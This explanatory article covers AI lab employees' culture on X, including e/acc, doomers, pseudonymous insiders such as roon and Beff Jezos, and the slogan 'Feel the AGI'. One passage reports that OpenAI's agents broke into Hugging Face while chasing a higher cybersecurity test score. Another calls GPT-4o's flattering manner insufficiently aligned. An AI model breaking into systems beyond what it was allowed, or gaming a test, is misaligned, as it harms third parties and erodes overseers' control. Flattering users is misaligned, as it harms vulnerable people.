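# How AI lab employees post on social media, and the accelerationist memes they use

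## Why AI lab employees post on X, and the ideas a reader needs first

AI labs are the companies that train the most capable artificial intelligence models, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta. Many of their employees discuss their work publicly, mostly on X (formerly Twitter), where they share a stock of jokes, slogans, hints and profile labels. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, announced on X on September 8, 2026 that he was resigning over safety, and that Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's research on aligning AI with human intentions, replied that Coxon was correct. Coxon's post soon had more than 100 million views. In Axios' *Elon Musk's X is the AI community group chat*, Sara Fischer and Madison Mills traced a "ferocious news cycle" about the dangers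 of AI to two employees posting on X.

### Why the industry gathers on one platform

Researchers, engineers, product staff and executives at AI labs post on X for reasons that follow from their jobs. Researchers circulate papers or defend methods, engineers show demos, product managers announce launches, and executives may want to fill a vacancy or provoke a competitor. Fischer and Mills found all of this on X in real time, along with news of who is leaving which company. John Herrman's New York Magazine column *How Elon Musk's X Shapes the AI Boom* (2026) reports that people also arrange start-up deals in direct messages, argue over policy, and pass around anonymous leaks. An employee who stays off X therefore misses much of the field's daily business.

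Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, is one of the more enthusiastic users of X. Herrman describes him teasing products, trolling competitors, posting cryptic pronouncements and trying to be funny. Herrman writes that this is "closer to typical" in AI, though it might look reckless from the head of an influential company. Herrman also calls the entire industry addicted to X. That is a columnist's impression rather than a count, but the Axios reporters reached much the same conclusion eight months later.

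AI researchers and technology executives were already an influential part of Twitter (now X), known as "AI Twitter," when Elon Musk bought the company in October 2022. OpenAI released ChatGPT a month later, so the race that followed began among people who already read one another's posts every day. UnHerd (2025) reported an estimated 586 million monthly users for X and 6.4 million for Bluesky, one of its would-be replacements. It explained that people find it nearly impossible to switch networks when their friends stay on the old one.

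The pull of X is strong enough that OpenAI employees keep posting there even though a competitor owns it. Musk gave money to OpenAI at its founding, later fell out with Altman, and now runs xAI, a rival lab that has acquired X. xAI's model, Grok, can read a user's timeline through a connected account.

Prominent people in AI are still joining or returning to X. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, opened an account in July 2026 with a post supporting open models, which anyone can download. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta resumed posting the same year after leaving his 2009 account mostly idle. Researchers at Chinese labs use X to reach readers abroad, and Axios, drawing on reporting by Wired, credits this in part for the popularity of open models. The audience on X also supports live shows such as TBPN, which AI insiders watch, though the shows don't always draw as many viewers as cable television.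 OpenAI bought TBPN for a rumored "low hundreds of millions," according to the Financial Times. The term "vibe coding," now the ordinary name for writing software by prompting an AI, also started on X, in a 2025 post by Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI.

Altman also used the word "vibes" in a memo to OpenAI's staff in late 2025, as Google was pulling ahead with its Gemini 3 model. He warned that Google's progress could "create some temporary economic headwinds for our company" and expected "the vibes out there to be rough for a bit," as quoted by The Decoder from The Information, which broke the story. Stephanie Palazzolo, in *Why OpenAI Should Worry About Google's Pretraining Prowess*, traced the trouble to pretraining, the early stage in which a model learns from a large body of data. Google had improved its pretraining, while OpenAI had recently struggled with it.

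In the memo, Altman told staff to expect a bad mood outside the company but assured them that the company itself was "doing remarkably well." Herrman interprets the memo as an executive acknowledging the power of X, and writes that the rough vibes "are made up of a bunch of tweets." Altman's phrase could just as easily refer to newspapers, investors and job candidates.

The AI crowd has a lot of influence in the industry but is a small part of X. Fischer and Mills call AI enthusiasts a "tiny subset" of X's users, though they give no number. X is also no longer the biggest service of its type. Threads, Meta's competitor to X, had 141.5 million daily mobile users in January 2026, while X had 125 million, according to figures from the analytics firm Similarweb cited by Axios. UnHerd's much larger number for X counts monthly users, so it can't be compared with these daily figures.

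Lab employees are a smaller group still. In *The AI-Obsessed Are Driving Themselves Mad*, Herrman (2024) sorted the people who speculate about AI on X, Discord and Reddit into fans, critics, doomers, accelerationists, grifters and "rare insiders." Much of what a casual reader sees about the labs on X therefore probably comes from people who have never worked at one.

### AGI, accelerationists, doomers and decels

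AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work. Definitions vary, so two employees who both post that AGI is two years away may be making different predictions. Columbia Journalism Review says the term usually means a system that can equal or beat humans at "any cognitive task." Io Dodds, in *Inside the political split between AI designers that could decide our future*, a February 2024 article for The Independent, describes AGI as matching people at any task, which would include physical work such as plumbing and surgery.

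Accelerationism, in talk about AI, is the view that companies should develop the technology as fast as they can. It is unrelated to the violent far-right movement of the same name. Fortune (2023) traces the word's older history to the British philosopher Nick Land. Land saw capitalism as a force with its own momentum and thought that speeding it up would break apart the existing social order, without necessarily leaving people better off. Supporters of the version popular in Silicon Valley also want speed, but they expect it to turn out well for people.

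Accelerationists use "doomer" and "decel" as disparaging names for their opponents. A doomer fears that AI will end in catastrophe, and a decel, short for decelerationist, wants to slow AI down. Posters often use the words interchangeably, but the first describes a forecast and the second a policy, and people can hold either without the other. An engineer may have a high "p(doom)," the field's term for a person's estimate of the probability that AI destroys humanity, and still believe that a pause would only hand the lead to someone less careful. Someone else may want a slowdown because of lost jobs and have no opinion about extinction.

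"Doomer" also covers people who want different things. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky has called for a worldwide ban on advanced AI development, backed by military force. Andrew Critch, who heads the safety research firm Encultured AI, told Dodds that humanity faces "an extinction threat from the way we're handling AI," but he proposes giving a representative range of people the power to refuse a dangerous project. Many doomers have ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to work out how to do the most good and has put much of its money and talent into preventing an AI catastrophe.

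### What effective accelerationism holds

Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, began in 2022, and its name is a pun on effective altruism. The earliest known text is a newsletter that four pseudonymous X users published in May of that year. The leading voice among them was "Beff Jezos," whom Forbes identified in December 2023 as Guillaume Verdon, a Canadian physicist and former Google engineer. The doctrine is based on the second law of thermodynamics, by which the energy in a closed system spreads out until it can do no more useful work. The physicist Jeremy England has proposed that the universe favors forms of matter that hasten this spreading, including life. From this contested theory, e/acc supporters conclude that the purpose of life is to use ever more energy, so humanity should expand to the stars. "Acceleration or death are the only two options," Verdon wrote. Supporters believe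 this expansion requires ever stronger forms of intelligence, and Verdon sees capitalism as one of these and AGI as the next. They argue that government regulation only delays the expansion. Most consider the risks of AGI negligible, and they argue that many AGIs competing in a free market would contain any risks better than a regulator could.

The argument is weakest where it moves from physics to ethics. England's proposal, if true, describes what matter tends to do, and a tendency does not create a duty. If the universe favors the spreading of energy anyway, venture capital isn't needed to make it happen. Other critics object to the future e/acc could lead to. Verdon has said he is comfortable with the idea that machines might replace biological humans. Rohan Pandey, an AI research engineer and e/acc organizer, prefers to call that outcome evolution. Critch suspects that many supporters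 either do not believe in the risk of extinction "or think that it's okay."

Many supporters never adopted the physics. Pandey told Dodds that building AI follows "the fundamental thermodynamic will of the universe," but Nick Davidov, a venture capitalist who also backs e/acc, wanted only to solve present problems with more technology, and said he worried about clerical workers in Pakistan and Indonesia losing their jobs to it. Malcolm Collins, a leader of the movement for higher birth rates, looked for allies in e/acc and found no conferences, meetings or foundations, only memes, blog posts and a loose set of people using the name. Dodds concludes that what supporters oppose matters far more to them than agreement on any doctrine, so someone who declares support for e/acc may believe a cosmic theory of energy or may just dislike regulation.

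Dan Hendrycks, who directs the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, has a less flattering explanation for e/acc's appeal. Hendrycks argues that researchers earn "obscene amounts of money" to automate other people's jobs, and that they take comfort in e/acc because it presents them as heroes. This guess about their motives is shrewd, but Hendrycks opposes e/acc and offers no survey of researchers to support it.

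### Belief, post, mood and policy

A researcher may post something without believing it, or believe something that colleagues don't, and even a belief that colleagues share may not lead the company to act. Readers easily overlook this and treat an employee's post as a sign of what the company will do.

A post may not reflect what its author believes. People post in front of colleagues, rivals, recruiters and strangers, and they may aim to amuse, provoke, advertise or please a friend as much as to report a belief. Other public gestures are ambiguous in the same way. In November 2023 the musician Grimes played a DJ set at an e/acc party, in a room hung with banners reading "ACCELERATE OR DIE." Grimes said she "deeply disagree[d]" with the movement and had gone into "enemy territory" to encourage discussion, but nobody could have learned that from a photograph of the evening. Similarly, readers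 can't tell from a slogan on X alone whether the author means it or is making fun of the people who do.

The mood of a group of posters is the dominant tone of what they publish. It describes the feed, where the people who post most take up the most space. If a lab employs 3,000 people and 30 of them post every day, someone who reads all the posts by those 30 will know their temper very well but almost nothing about the other 2,970 employees.

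A shared mood can also lead people to misread events. When OpenAI's board fired Altman on November 17, 2023, accelerationists on X decided within hours that the safety faction was responsible. Christian Lewis, a young AI entrepreneur, called it a "doomer terrorist opening salvo." The investor Marc Andreessen posted "E/acc!" and, as Fortune reported, shared a thread attacking "doomer people." Yet a person familiar with the board's thinking told Dodds that existential risk had played little part in the decision, and that the directors mainly worried that Altman was gaining power and escaping their supervision. This account comes from one anonymous source who was close to the board and therefore not neutral, but later reporting that employees had accused Altman of dishonesty fits it better than it fits a philosophical conflict.

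Even a chief executive's stated beliefs are a poor guide to company policy, which is what a firm has decided and what it does. Altman wrote in 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity." In 2023 he signed a statement from the Center for AI Safety that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war, according to Platformer's *Sam Altman's second thoughts*. Over the same years OpenAI set up a for-profit arm, took on investors and brought its products to market, and soon afterward it relaxed a long-standing ban on military uses. A reader who took Altman's warnings for company policy would have expected OpenAI to move much more slowly. The warnings may still have been sincere, since a person can fear a technology and also think it safest in their own hands.

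Hendrycks goes further, saying that competition determines what the labs do almost regardless of what anyone inside them thinks: "Other intentions, other ideologies, don't really matter that much." If he is right, an employee's post could be sincere and typical of the whole staff and still reveal little about what the company will do next.

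## Pseudonymous insider accounts

Some widely read AI lab employees post on X under invented names, which makes it even harder to judge what a post reveals about the company. A pseudonymous insider account is one that does not use its owner's real name, but whose readers know or have good reason to believe that the owner works at an AI lab.

Pseudonymous accounts differ in what they conceal. Some people name their employer but not themselves. The main example is roon (@tszzl), who has posted openly as an OpenAI employee. Others hide both, as Beff Jezos, the leading voice of e/acc, did until December 2023. Self-styled leakers claim inside knowledge of a lab, but nobody can confirm that they have ever worked there.

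Only the open pseudonym clearly fits the definition of a pseudonymous insider account. Leakers may not be insiders at all, and Jezos turned out to be a former Google engineer with his own start-up. But they all appear in the same feed, tell similar jokes and seem to know more than they can say.

### roon and OpenAI

The Cognitive Revolution's December 2024 podcast episode *roon's Heroic Duty* introduces roon as "an influential Twitter Anon from OpenAI's technical staff." In it roon, still using his pseudonym, debates AGI and the risk of human extinction with Liron Shapira. His audience was already large in March 2024, when Connor Leahy, who then ran the AI safety company Conjecture, told roon that "literally hundreds of thousands of people" followed and listened to him.

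Leahy wrote this during a long public argument, which *Read the Roon*, a post by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi), reproduces with commentary. Mowshowitz takes the danger of AI catastrophe seriously but admires roon, and calls him one of the few candidates for a "Worthy Opponent" on the subject. He also recalls that roon's profile once carried a version of "the spice must flow," a line associated with the *Dune* novels, where interstellar travel depends on a drug called spice. Roon used it to mean that AI development has to go ahead.

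The argument began when roon posted that AI was accelerating and that almost nothing had to change for researchers to reach AGI. He said it was therefore pointless to worry about when it would arrive, and that people should worry about ordinary matters instead: "Do your parents hate you? Does your wife love you?" He added that he, half his colleagues and Altman "could drop dead and AGI would still happen." He wrote that readers should find this "all the more clarifying coming from someone at OpenAI," because if he felt no control, nobody else should.

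Many people replied that people have to build AGI. PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt advanced AI development, pointed out that building it takes large numbers of very expensive engineers and an unbroken supply chain for extremely complex hardware. A poster called Simeon estimated that fewer than 200 people at the frontier were irreplaceable and that OpenAI was more than a year ahead, so any one of those people could change when AGI arrived. Tolga Bilge, another critic, accepted much of roon's reasoning. Bilge wrote that governments had to step in because a less responsible company would take OpenAI's place if it paused.

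Bilge's reply points to a gap in roon's argument. Even if no single company or employee can stop a race, all the companies and governments together might be able to. If Simeon is right, individuals have more power than either roon or Bilge allowed, but Simeon offered no evidence for the figure of 200. OpenAI's lead also did not last, and by late 2025 Altman was warning his staff about Google.

Leahy criticized e/acc as an ideology that preaches submission to a higher force while adopting the look of power, and he thought roon had surrendered his own judgment in a similar way. Roon replied that he was not "e/acc" and was "repelled by the idea of letting the strongest replicator win." He said Leahy was "obviously not powerless" and should do what he could for his cause. But roon thought that most people have no insight into whether AGI will cause ruin, and that it was bad for them to spend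 their lives worrying about it. His own creed was to "find your duty and do it without fretting about the outcome." Leahy answered that this amounted to following orders.

thezvi noticed that roon had shifted his ground. It is good advice not to waste time worrying about things one cannot affect. But the first post went much further and told everyone that nobody could affect AGI, and thezvi thought this both false and harmful. Roon's reply to Leahy is the more careful statement of his view and probably the better guide to it. The earlier post was the one that set off the argument, however, and a reader who saw only that post would have taken him for a fatalist.

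Roon also called himself "generally optimistic about AI technology" and said that when planned releases had worried him, he had gone to OpenAI's leaders to try to influence them. "In each case I was wrong to worry," he wrote. He said that during the crisis over Altman's firing, he had reminded people that alignment research was vital.

thezvi took the remark about releases to mean that roon had raised real concerns and the company had handled them. Leahy was suspicious precisely because the leaders had found roon so easy to reassure. Roon did not name the releases or describe what he had feared, so readers have no way to choose between these interpretations. He could have written the same sentence at a company that fixed every problem he raised or at one whose managers were simply good at calming people down.

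OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later spoke as if people could control the speed of AI. In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Altman said the incident had forced OpenAI to pause its model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). He then told a podcast, "We may have to pace the rate of AI development," so that society would have time to adapt to new capabilities. According to Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026), employees of the leading labs signed a statement the same month, titled "Pacing the Frontier," asking the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI down if that ever became necessary.

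The signatories included senior executives, and they were asking for roughly what Bilge had asked for in 2024. Roon, by contrast, had presented his own lack of control as the insider's view. He could still answer that one company's pause did not stop its rivals.

### The quarrel over GPT-4o

Roon can also be harsh about OpenAI's products. GPT-4o was an older OpenAI model whose warm, flattering manner had left some users deeply attached to it. By November 2025, OpenAI faced four recent lawsuits over suicides. The company was also passing sensitive conversations from GPT-4o to its newer model, GPT-5, without telling users clearly, according to the blog post *AI Craziness*. During this period, roon called GPT-4o "an insufficiently aligned model" and said he hoped it would die soon.

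Devoted users were angry, and one replied with what *AI Craziness* treats as a death threat or close to one. Roon responded sarcastically, "very normal behavior, nothing to be worried about here." When someone said the accompanying image looked like an album cover, he agreed that it was rather good. Others pointed out an apparent contradiction. Mason Dean compared the new remark with one from 2024 in which roon had called the models alive, and a poster called Janus observed that it makes no sense to hope something dies unless it is alive.

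Roon also wrote more gently about GPT-4o's users. He reported "an outpouring of messages" from extremely depressed people who told him that talking to a chatbot, nearly always GPT-4o, kept them from a darker place. He thought this was "probably a good thing" unless it replaced something better in the long run, which he said nobody could judge from a distance. He admitted that he might have known how common such cases were, but said that facing them directly was different.

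An OpenAI employee was publicly calling one of his company's most loved products unsafe while the company faced lawsuits over it, which would have surprised a reader who expected an accelerationist cheerleader. A poster called snav also criticized the model and thought it disgraceful that OpenAI still let people use it. Snav understood why roon considered GPT-4o unaligned, because it left restraint to the user, and called this a liability risk for OpenAI. The threat also shows an ordinary reason to use a pseudonym, since a stranger who is angry about a chatbot will find it harder to reach an employee whose name and address he doesn't know.

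### How Forbes unmasked Beff Jezos

Emily Baker-White, a reporter at Forbes, published the identity of Beff Jezos on December 1, 2023, when the account had about 50,000 followers. Forbes' *Who Is BasedBeffJezos, The Leader Of The Tech Elite’s ‘E/Acc’ Movement?* explains that the magazine first matched details Jezos had let slip about himself with public facts about Guillaume Verdon. Catalin Grigoras, who directs the National Center for Media Forensics, then compared recordings of Jezos with talks Verdon had given. Forbes reported that the speaker in one recording was 2,954,870 times more likely to be Verdon than to be anyone else.

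Forensic analysts usually report such a number as a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the similarity between two recordings would be if one person had made both than if two different people had. To get the odds that Jezos was Verdon, one multiplies this ratio by the odds before anyone listened to the recordings. If Jezos could at first have been any of 8 billion people, the voice evidence would still leave odds of about 2,700 to 1 against Verdon. If the biographical details had already narrowed the field to 10,000 people, the same evidence would give odds of nearly 300 to 1 in his favor. Matching those details was therefore essential to the identification. Verdon then confirmed to Forbes that he ran the account.

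Forbes said that naming Jezos was in the public interest because his influence was growing. Pirate Wires' *Thot Police* (2023), published the next day, called the article a "dox," meaning that it revealed someone's private identity against his wishes. It accused Baker-White of implying that Jezos's posts came close to white supremacy, and it said that Verdon had given his interview "under extreme emotional duress." Forbes described the same interview as wide-ranging and said that Verdon had praised his philosophy in it. Both descriptions could be accurate, since a man who learns that a magazine is about to name him may well decide to make his case while he can. Live Players' podcast episode *Who Is Beff Jezos?* asked why journalists should decide who may stay anonymous. Other critics disliked a magazine's use of a forensic laboratory to identify someone because of his opinions.

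Growing influence is a weak reason to name somebody. By that standard a reporter could unmask anyone who became popular, including roon, whose audience was several times larger a few months later. Verdon's business is a better reason. He founded Extropic, an AI hardware start-up, in 2022, and as Jezos he argued for building AI as fast as possible and keeping regulators away from it. His readers could not tell that he stood to gain if they agreed with him. Forbes could perhaps have revealed the business and withheld the name, but probably few other former Google quantum computing engineers had secretive AI hardware companies, so readers might have identified him anyway.

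Verdon's work history also affects whether Jezos counts as an insider. TFTC's *Beff Jezos, E/acc Movement, Physics, Computation & AGI* (2024) traces his path from a doctorate in quantum machine learning to quantum computing at Google and then to Extropic. He started Extropic the same year e/acc appeared, so he may have created Jezos while he was still at Google, as an employee of a very large company writing in secret, or after he left, as a founder promoting the market he hoped to sell to. In either case, readers did not know where he worked, so his authority with them came from his ideas and jokes. Roon's readers, by contrast, have his employer in mind whenever he writes about AGI.

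### Leakers whose access nobody can confirm

Some posters claim inside knowledge but offer no proof. Their followers usually judge them by whether their predictions come true, but lucky guesses make this a poor test. Suppose 200 accounts each guess which of ten equally likely weeks a lab will choose for its next release. About 20 will be right by luck, and if they all guess the same way about the following release, about two will be right both times. Those two will look like insiders, particularly if they delete their wrong guesses. Even a poster who knows a release date may have learned it from someone in marketing who has never seen the research.

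Some readers put a lot of effort into interpreting pseudonymous insider claims. In *Thane Ruthenis's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, Ruthenis tried to work out from the latest "OpenAI Twitter freakout," as he called it, what had happened in private. One commenter thought it relatively likely that OpenAI or Altman had staged the whole episode, citing Eliezer Yudkowsky's point that OpenAI benefits from confusion over people who claim advances or present themselves as whistleblowers.

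People who claimed the episode was staged offered only Altman's reputation for political maneuvering as evidence, and a company can gain from a rumor it didn't start. Yudkowsky's point is more convincing. When fake leaks are common, an employee with a real warning looks much like the people who make things up, and a lab can ignore the warning as easily as the fakes.

### Candour, jokes and accountability

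Roon's pseudonym protects him from harassment, and from a future employer who searches for his name, much better than it protects him from his current boss. An employer can probably work out who is behind an open pseudonym even if strangers cannot, and roon by his own account took his worries to OpenAI's leaders in person. Employees who use their own names can be at least as blunt. Leo Gao, a member of OpenAI's technical staff who signed "Pacing the Frontier," compared the coming "intelligence explosion" to a "runaway nuclear chain reaction," Axios reported. A pseudonym may still help a person who would otherwise say nothing, but readers cannot tell from frank posts alone, including roon's, whether it did.

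A pseudonym gives roon more freedom to play a part. Someone who posts as an invented character can write something mystical and be flippant about a death threat on the same day, and readers accept both as part of the performance. A vice president who did the same under a real name would worry the company's customers. But readers have to guess which posts roon means seriously. When he wrote about the "dance of the gods" and told people not to fret over it, some took this as spiritual advice and others as a confession from inside OpenAI.

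He also deletes posts. In the 2024 argument he denied doing this to protect secrets, saying he would never post one in the first place. He said he deleted posts that people were likely to misunderstand, and he called those who took screenshots antisocial. This rule is reasonable for jokes, but less so for a claim about the future of humanity that he had asked people to take more seriously because of where he worked. Bilge, for instance, was left answering a reply from roon that other readers could no longer see.

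People can still hold a pseudonymous poster partly to account, because a long-lived account has a reputation its owner would not want to lose. Mason Dean didn't need roon's legal name to confront him with his own words from the year before. Readers mainly lack the facts they need to judge how much weight to give those words. "Technical staff" at OpenAI covers many kinds of work, and someone who trains new models knows different things from someone who maintains the company's software. If a pseudonymous employee changes teams or resigns, readers may learn of it late or never, and may go on treating old knowledge as current.

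### Can OpenAI still disown roon?

Deniability here means that a company can plausibly refuse responsibility for what an employee posts. OpenAI can say that roon speaks only for himself, but it could say this about any employee with a named account. His pseudonym adds only a little more distance, because the company never has to confirm that he works there. Deep Tech Week's *Roon*, a speaker page for a technology event, lists "OpenAI" under his name and then describes him as "not formally affiliated with OpenAI," which gave him the company's prestige without formally connecting the company to him. The description is most likely just wrong, since he had said the opposite himself.

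Most of Roon's audience does not separate his views from OpenAI's. Bilge attributed the post about control to "Roon, who works at OpenAI," and used it as evidence of what the company could and could not do. The Cognitive Revolution advertised its episode with him as offering insights into "how OpenAI's team views AI's future," although he was the only guest and listeners did not know his position on that team. Roon encouraged this reading by citing his job as a reason to believe him, so he has little reason to complain about it.

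So OpenAI can deny that roon's posts are its policy, but it can't credibly deny that someone on its staff holds these views. When Altman said that the industry might have to pace itself, reporters could ask him what OpenAI would do about it and check a year later whether it had. Nobody can hold OpenAI to roon's opinion of GPT-4o in the same way. The company also has little to gain by publicly contradicting him about the model, because that would confirm his connection with the company and draw more attention to the criticism.

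Concealment protected Extropic much better while it lasted. Before December 2023, nobody outside the company knew of its link to Jezos, so nobody could ask it about his posts. Once Verdon confirmed the link, readers could connect every old post to him and his company, including posts he might have worded differently under his own name.

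## "Feel the AGI": what the slogan meant and what it came to mean

"Feel the AGI" is probably the best-known slogan from an AI lab. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and for years its chief scientist, made it popular among his colleagues to urge them to believe that AGI was close. He was growing more afraid of AI in the same period, and several people at OpenAI and Anthropic who have since described a similar sense of AGI did not enjoy it. On X, though, the slogan is easy to mistake for accelerationism.

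### From a party to a press briefing

Karen Hao and Charlie Warzel introduced the phrase to the public in *Inside the Chaos at OpenAI*, which The Atlantic published in November 2023, within days of Sam Altman's firing. They reported that Sutskever repeated "feel the AGI" constantly and led employees in chanting it at OpenAI's 2022 holiday party, just after the company released ChatGPT. Tech Policy Press, which interviewed Hao soon afterward, notes that the article drew on interviews with ten current and former employees. Those interviews are good evidence that the chant took place, but ten people could not know how many of their colleagues meant it.

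OpenAI's staff made jokes out of other office phrases too. The company had launched ChatGPT as a "low-key research preview." According to the article, as quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2023), some employees had bet on how many people would use ChatGPT in its first week, and the highest guess was 100,000. ChatGPT reached a million users in five days, and employees put the phrase on laptop stickers. OpenAI now has a merchandise line, which began with products for employees and which it calls "material embodiments of company culture." Strangers will probably take the sticker for a dull product label and miss the joke, whereas they assume they understand "Feel the AGI" at once.

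By February 2025 Altman was using the slogan to promote a product. He wrote on X that trying GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released later that month, had been more of a "feel the AGI" moment for discerning testers than he had expected.

Sutskever had told a roomful of colleagues to feel the AGI together, but people outside the labs then began to use the phrase for a personal turning point. RealClearBooks' *A Conflict of AI Visions* (2026) reports that technology commenters on X agreed in the last days of 2025 that AGI had arrived. Anthropic had just updated its coding tool, Claude Code, so that it could finish complex programming tasks with far less supervision. *Feeling the AGI* (2026), a March post on the blog Approved Thoughts, is by a blogger who had followed AI almost since ChatGPT came out and had long thought it transformational, but had felt the AGI only the week before.

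Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, used the same verb on September 3, 2026, at a press briefing for the launch of GPT-6 Astra. *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) quotes him as saying it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era." Asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring that it had reached AGI, Brockman replied that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract, as it once had in the company's agreement with Microsoft. He called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept." The verb "feel" let him suggest to the press that AGI had arrived without making a testable claim.

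### The effigy and the bunker

Hao and Warzel also reported that Sutskever commissioned a wooden effigy of an "unaligned" AI for a retreat of OpenAI's leaders and set it on fire to show the company's commitment to its founding principles. The scene may have been less eerie to his San Francisco colleagues than it looks in print, because it probably reminded them of Burning Man, a Nevada festival where the crowd watches a giant wooden figure burn. Still, his choice to burn a dangerous AI suggests that he was worried about the technology.

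At a meeting in the summer of 2023, he began a sentence with "Once we all get into the bunker," and a researcher interrupted to ask what bunker he meant. "We're definitely going to build a bunker before we release AGI," he replied, adding that going inside would be optional. Al-Sibai notes in *OpenAI's Top Scientist Wanted to "Build a Bunker Before We Release AGI"* that two other people present confirmed the exchange to Hao.

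Sutskever wanted the bunker mainly because he thought AGI would be so powerful that governments around the world would want it, and that the scientists who built it would need protection, according to Hetzner and Ivanova (2025), in *OpenAI ex-chief scientist planned for a doomsday bunker*. Neither he nor OpenAI answered their request for comment. The line about the bunker being optional may have been a dry joke.

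The Atlantic's *What Really Happened When OpenAI Turned on Sam Altman* reports that Sutskever had also changed his work. He had once spent most of his time making models more capable, but was now giving half of it to safety. The day after Altman's firing, Fortune (2023) reported that Sutskever had been concentrating on the dangers of superintelligence, AI that surpasses people, and that he believed it could arrive within ten years. He was alarmed because he believed in AGI. If he had thought it was a century away, he would have had no reason to plan a shelter for the people who will build it.

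Sutskever left OpenAI in 2024 and founded the company Safe Superintelligence. In November 2025, he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that another hundredfold increase in scale would make a difference to AI models but would not transform what they can do, and that the field had to return to research because models still generalize poorly. He was more reserved about existing models than the commenters on X who declared a month later that AGI had arrived.

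### What a speaker commits to

A person who posts "feel the AGI" could mean that AGI is near, that its effects will be enormous, that those effects will be good, or that it should come faster. People can hold some of these beliefs without the others. Sutskever thought AGI was near and feared what it might do. Someone else may expect great benefits but want a delay to make sure of them, and a third may want AI companies to hurry because AGI still looks far off.

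The slogan's wording supports at most the first two beliefs, that AGI is near and that it matters. It suggests that AGI is near because people can feel only what is already present or close enough to notice, and that it matters because people don't usually urge others to feel something trivial. The slogan only hints at these beliefs, since a command cannot be true or false. The verb doesn't indicate whether AGI will be good, since people can feel pain as well as pleasure, or how fast companies should build it.

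The setting can convey an attitude that the words leave out. Employees who chanted the phrase at a party, at a company that exists to build AGI, were presumably happy about it. But a reader who sees only those three words in a post on X lacks that context.

"Near" is also vague. Briefly's *Do You Feel the AGI Yet?* compares the forecasts of several lab chiefs. Dario Amodei of Anthropic has said that AGI, which he prefers to call "powerful AI," could be running by the end of 2026. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind says it might take another decade, while Altman has said that AGI "kind of went whooshing by" already. All three could sincerely say they feel the AGI while disagreeing by ten years about when it arrives.

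The sense that something momentous is happening reveals little about a person's hopes. In early 2026 Altman wrote on X, without using the whole slogan, that he had felt sad watching AI tools improve, including OpenAI's own, as Lichtenberg (2026) reported in Fortune. He plainly thought the technology was powerful, but he was not celebrating or asking for more speed. That February he told an audience in New Delhi that AGI felt "pretty close at this point" and that the pace was "stressful and anxiety-inducing," according to Tech Newsday's *Sam Altman says world "not prepared" as AGI feels close* (2026).

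An OpenAI engineer went further, writing on X, "I finally feel the existential threat that AI is posing." KFGO's *At OpenAI, alarm bells came from three different employees this week* says the post alluded to widespread job loss, so "existential" probably did not mean human extinction here. Both the engineer, who wrote "finally," and the blogger, who dated the feeling to a particular week, described a conviction that had arrived suddenly, and the engineer found it frightening.

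The third post is a joke. In *Reflections on 2025*, Samuel Albanie describes running at night past a glowing Google building in Mountain View, which he calls "a cathedral to linear algebra." He is badly out of breath and regrets the fifth bottle of sparkling water he took from an office kitchen. His subtitle lists "grading the homework of a minor deity" and then the acoustic preferences of Atlantic salmon. Albanie is making fun of reverence for AI, though the joke depends on readers recognizing that reverence and perhaps sharing a little of it. He claims at most that AI is a big thing, but quoting only the cathedral line could easily make him look like a worshipper.

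Three posts can't show how common any of these attitudes is, but they do show that a person can feel the AGI without wanting it sooner. Brockman is another example. Less than three months after he welcomed reporters to the AGI era, he and Altman called on AI labs to agree on limits to how smart superintelligence gets, with safeguards in place before each step up (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). The proposal may not be selfless, since it would bind OpenAI's rivals too, but it is still far from "acceleration or death."

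### Zeal, salesmanship or religion

Sutskever's colleagues knew much of the context behind the slogan. Some had heard him worry about governments and misaligned machines, and some had watched the effigy burn. When they repeated his phrase, they were expressing a shared conviction, and they could also be teasing him. The public first read about the chant in an article about a company in crisis, which also described the burning effigy but not the ordinary working days in between.

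Later accounts made the story stranger. Hao and Warzel had described a chant at a party, but Hanna and Bender (2025) write in *The Myth of AGI* that Sutskever would lead chants "around the office," which suggests he did it regularly. Vice wrote that he sounded like a man "bracing for a Judgment Day he was helping to usher in," although he had cited greedy governments as his reason for the bunker.

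Other outsiders hear a sales pitch. After Brockman's briefing, Siegler argued that AGI had become a marketing term and called it disappointing that OpenAI was so "flippant" about it. OpenAI gains when people believe that AGI is close. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) points out that investors have valued the company at $300 billion in a deal meant to fund AGI research. Even fear can help. Tech Policy Press observed in 2023 that talk of a breakthrough at OpenAI made its products seem "both powerful and fearsome." Because of this financial interest, even a worried post isn't proof of sincerity. The interest doesn't prove that employees are insincere, though, and it doesn't explain well why they would chant at a private staff party.

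The comparison with religion is the most serious of these criticisms. Alex Hanna, a researcher on the social effects of AI, and the linguist Emily Bender cite the chant as an example of the "mysticism" around AGI. They argue that the term is so vague that its promoters can define it to suit themselves. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work, while a leaked agreement with Microsoft defines it as $100 billion in profit. They say believers expect either a benevolent "robot god" that brings limitless abundance or a hostile superintelligence that wipes people out. They argue that this story lets companies avoid accountability and attract public money, and that it helped persuade the US House of Representatives to pass a ten-year moratorium on state regulation of AI as part of a funding bill.

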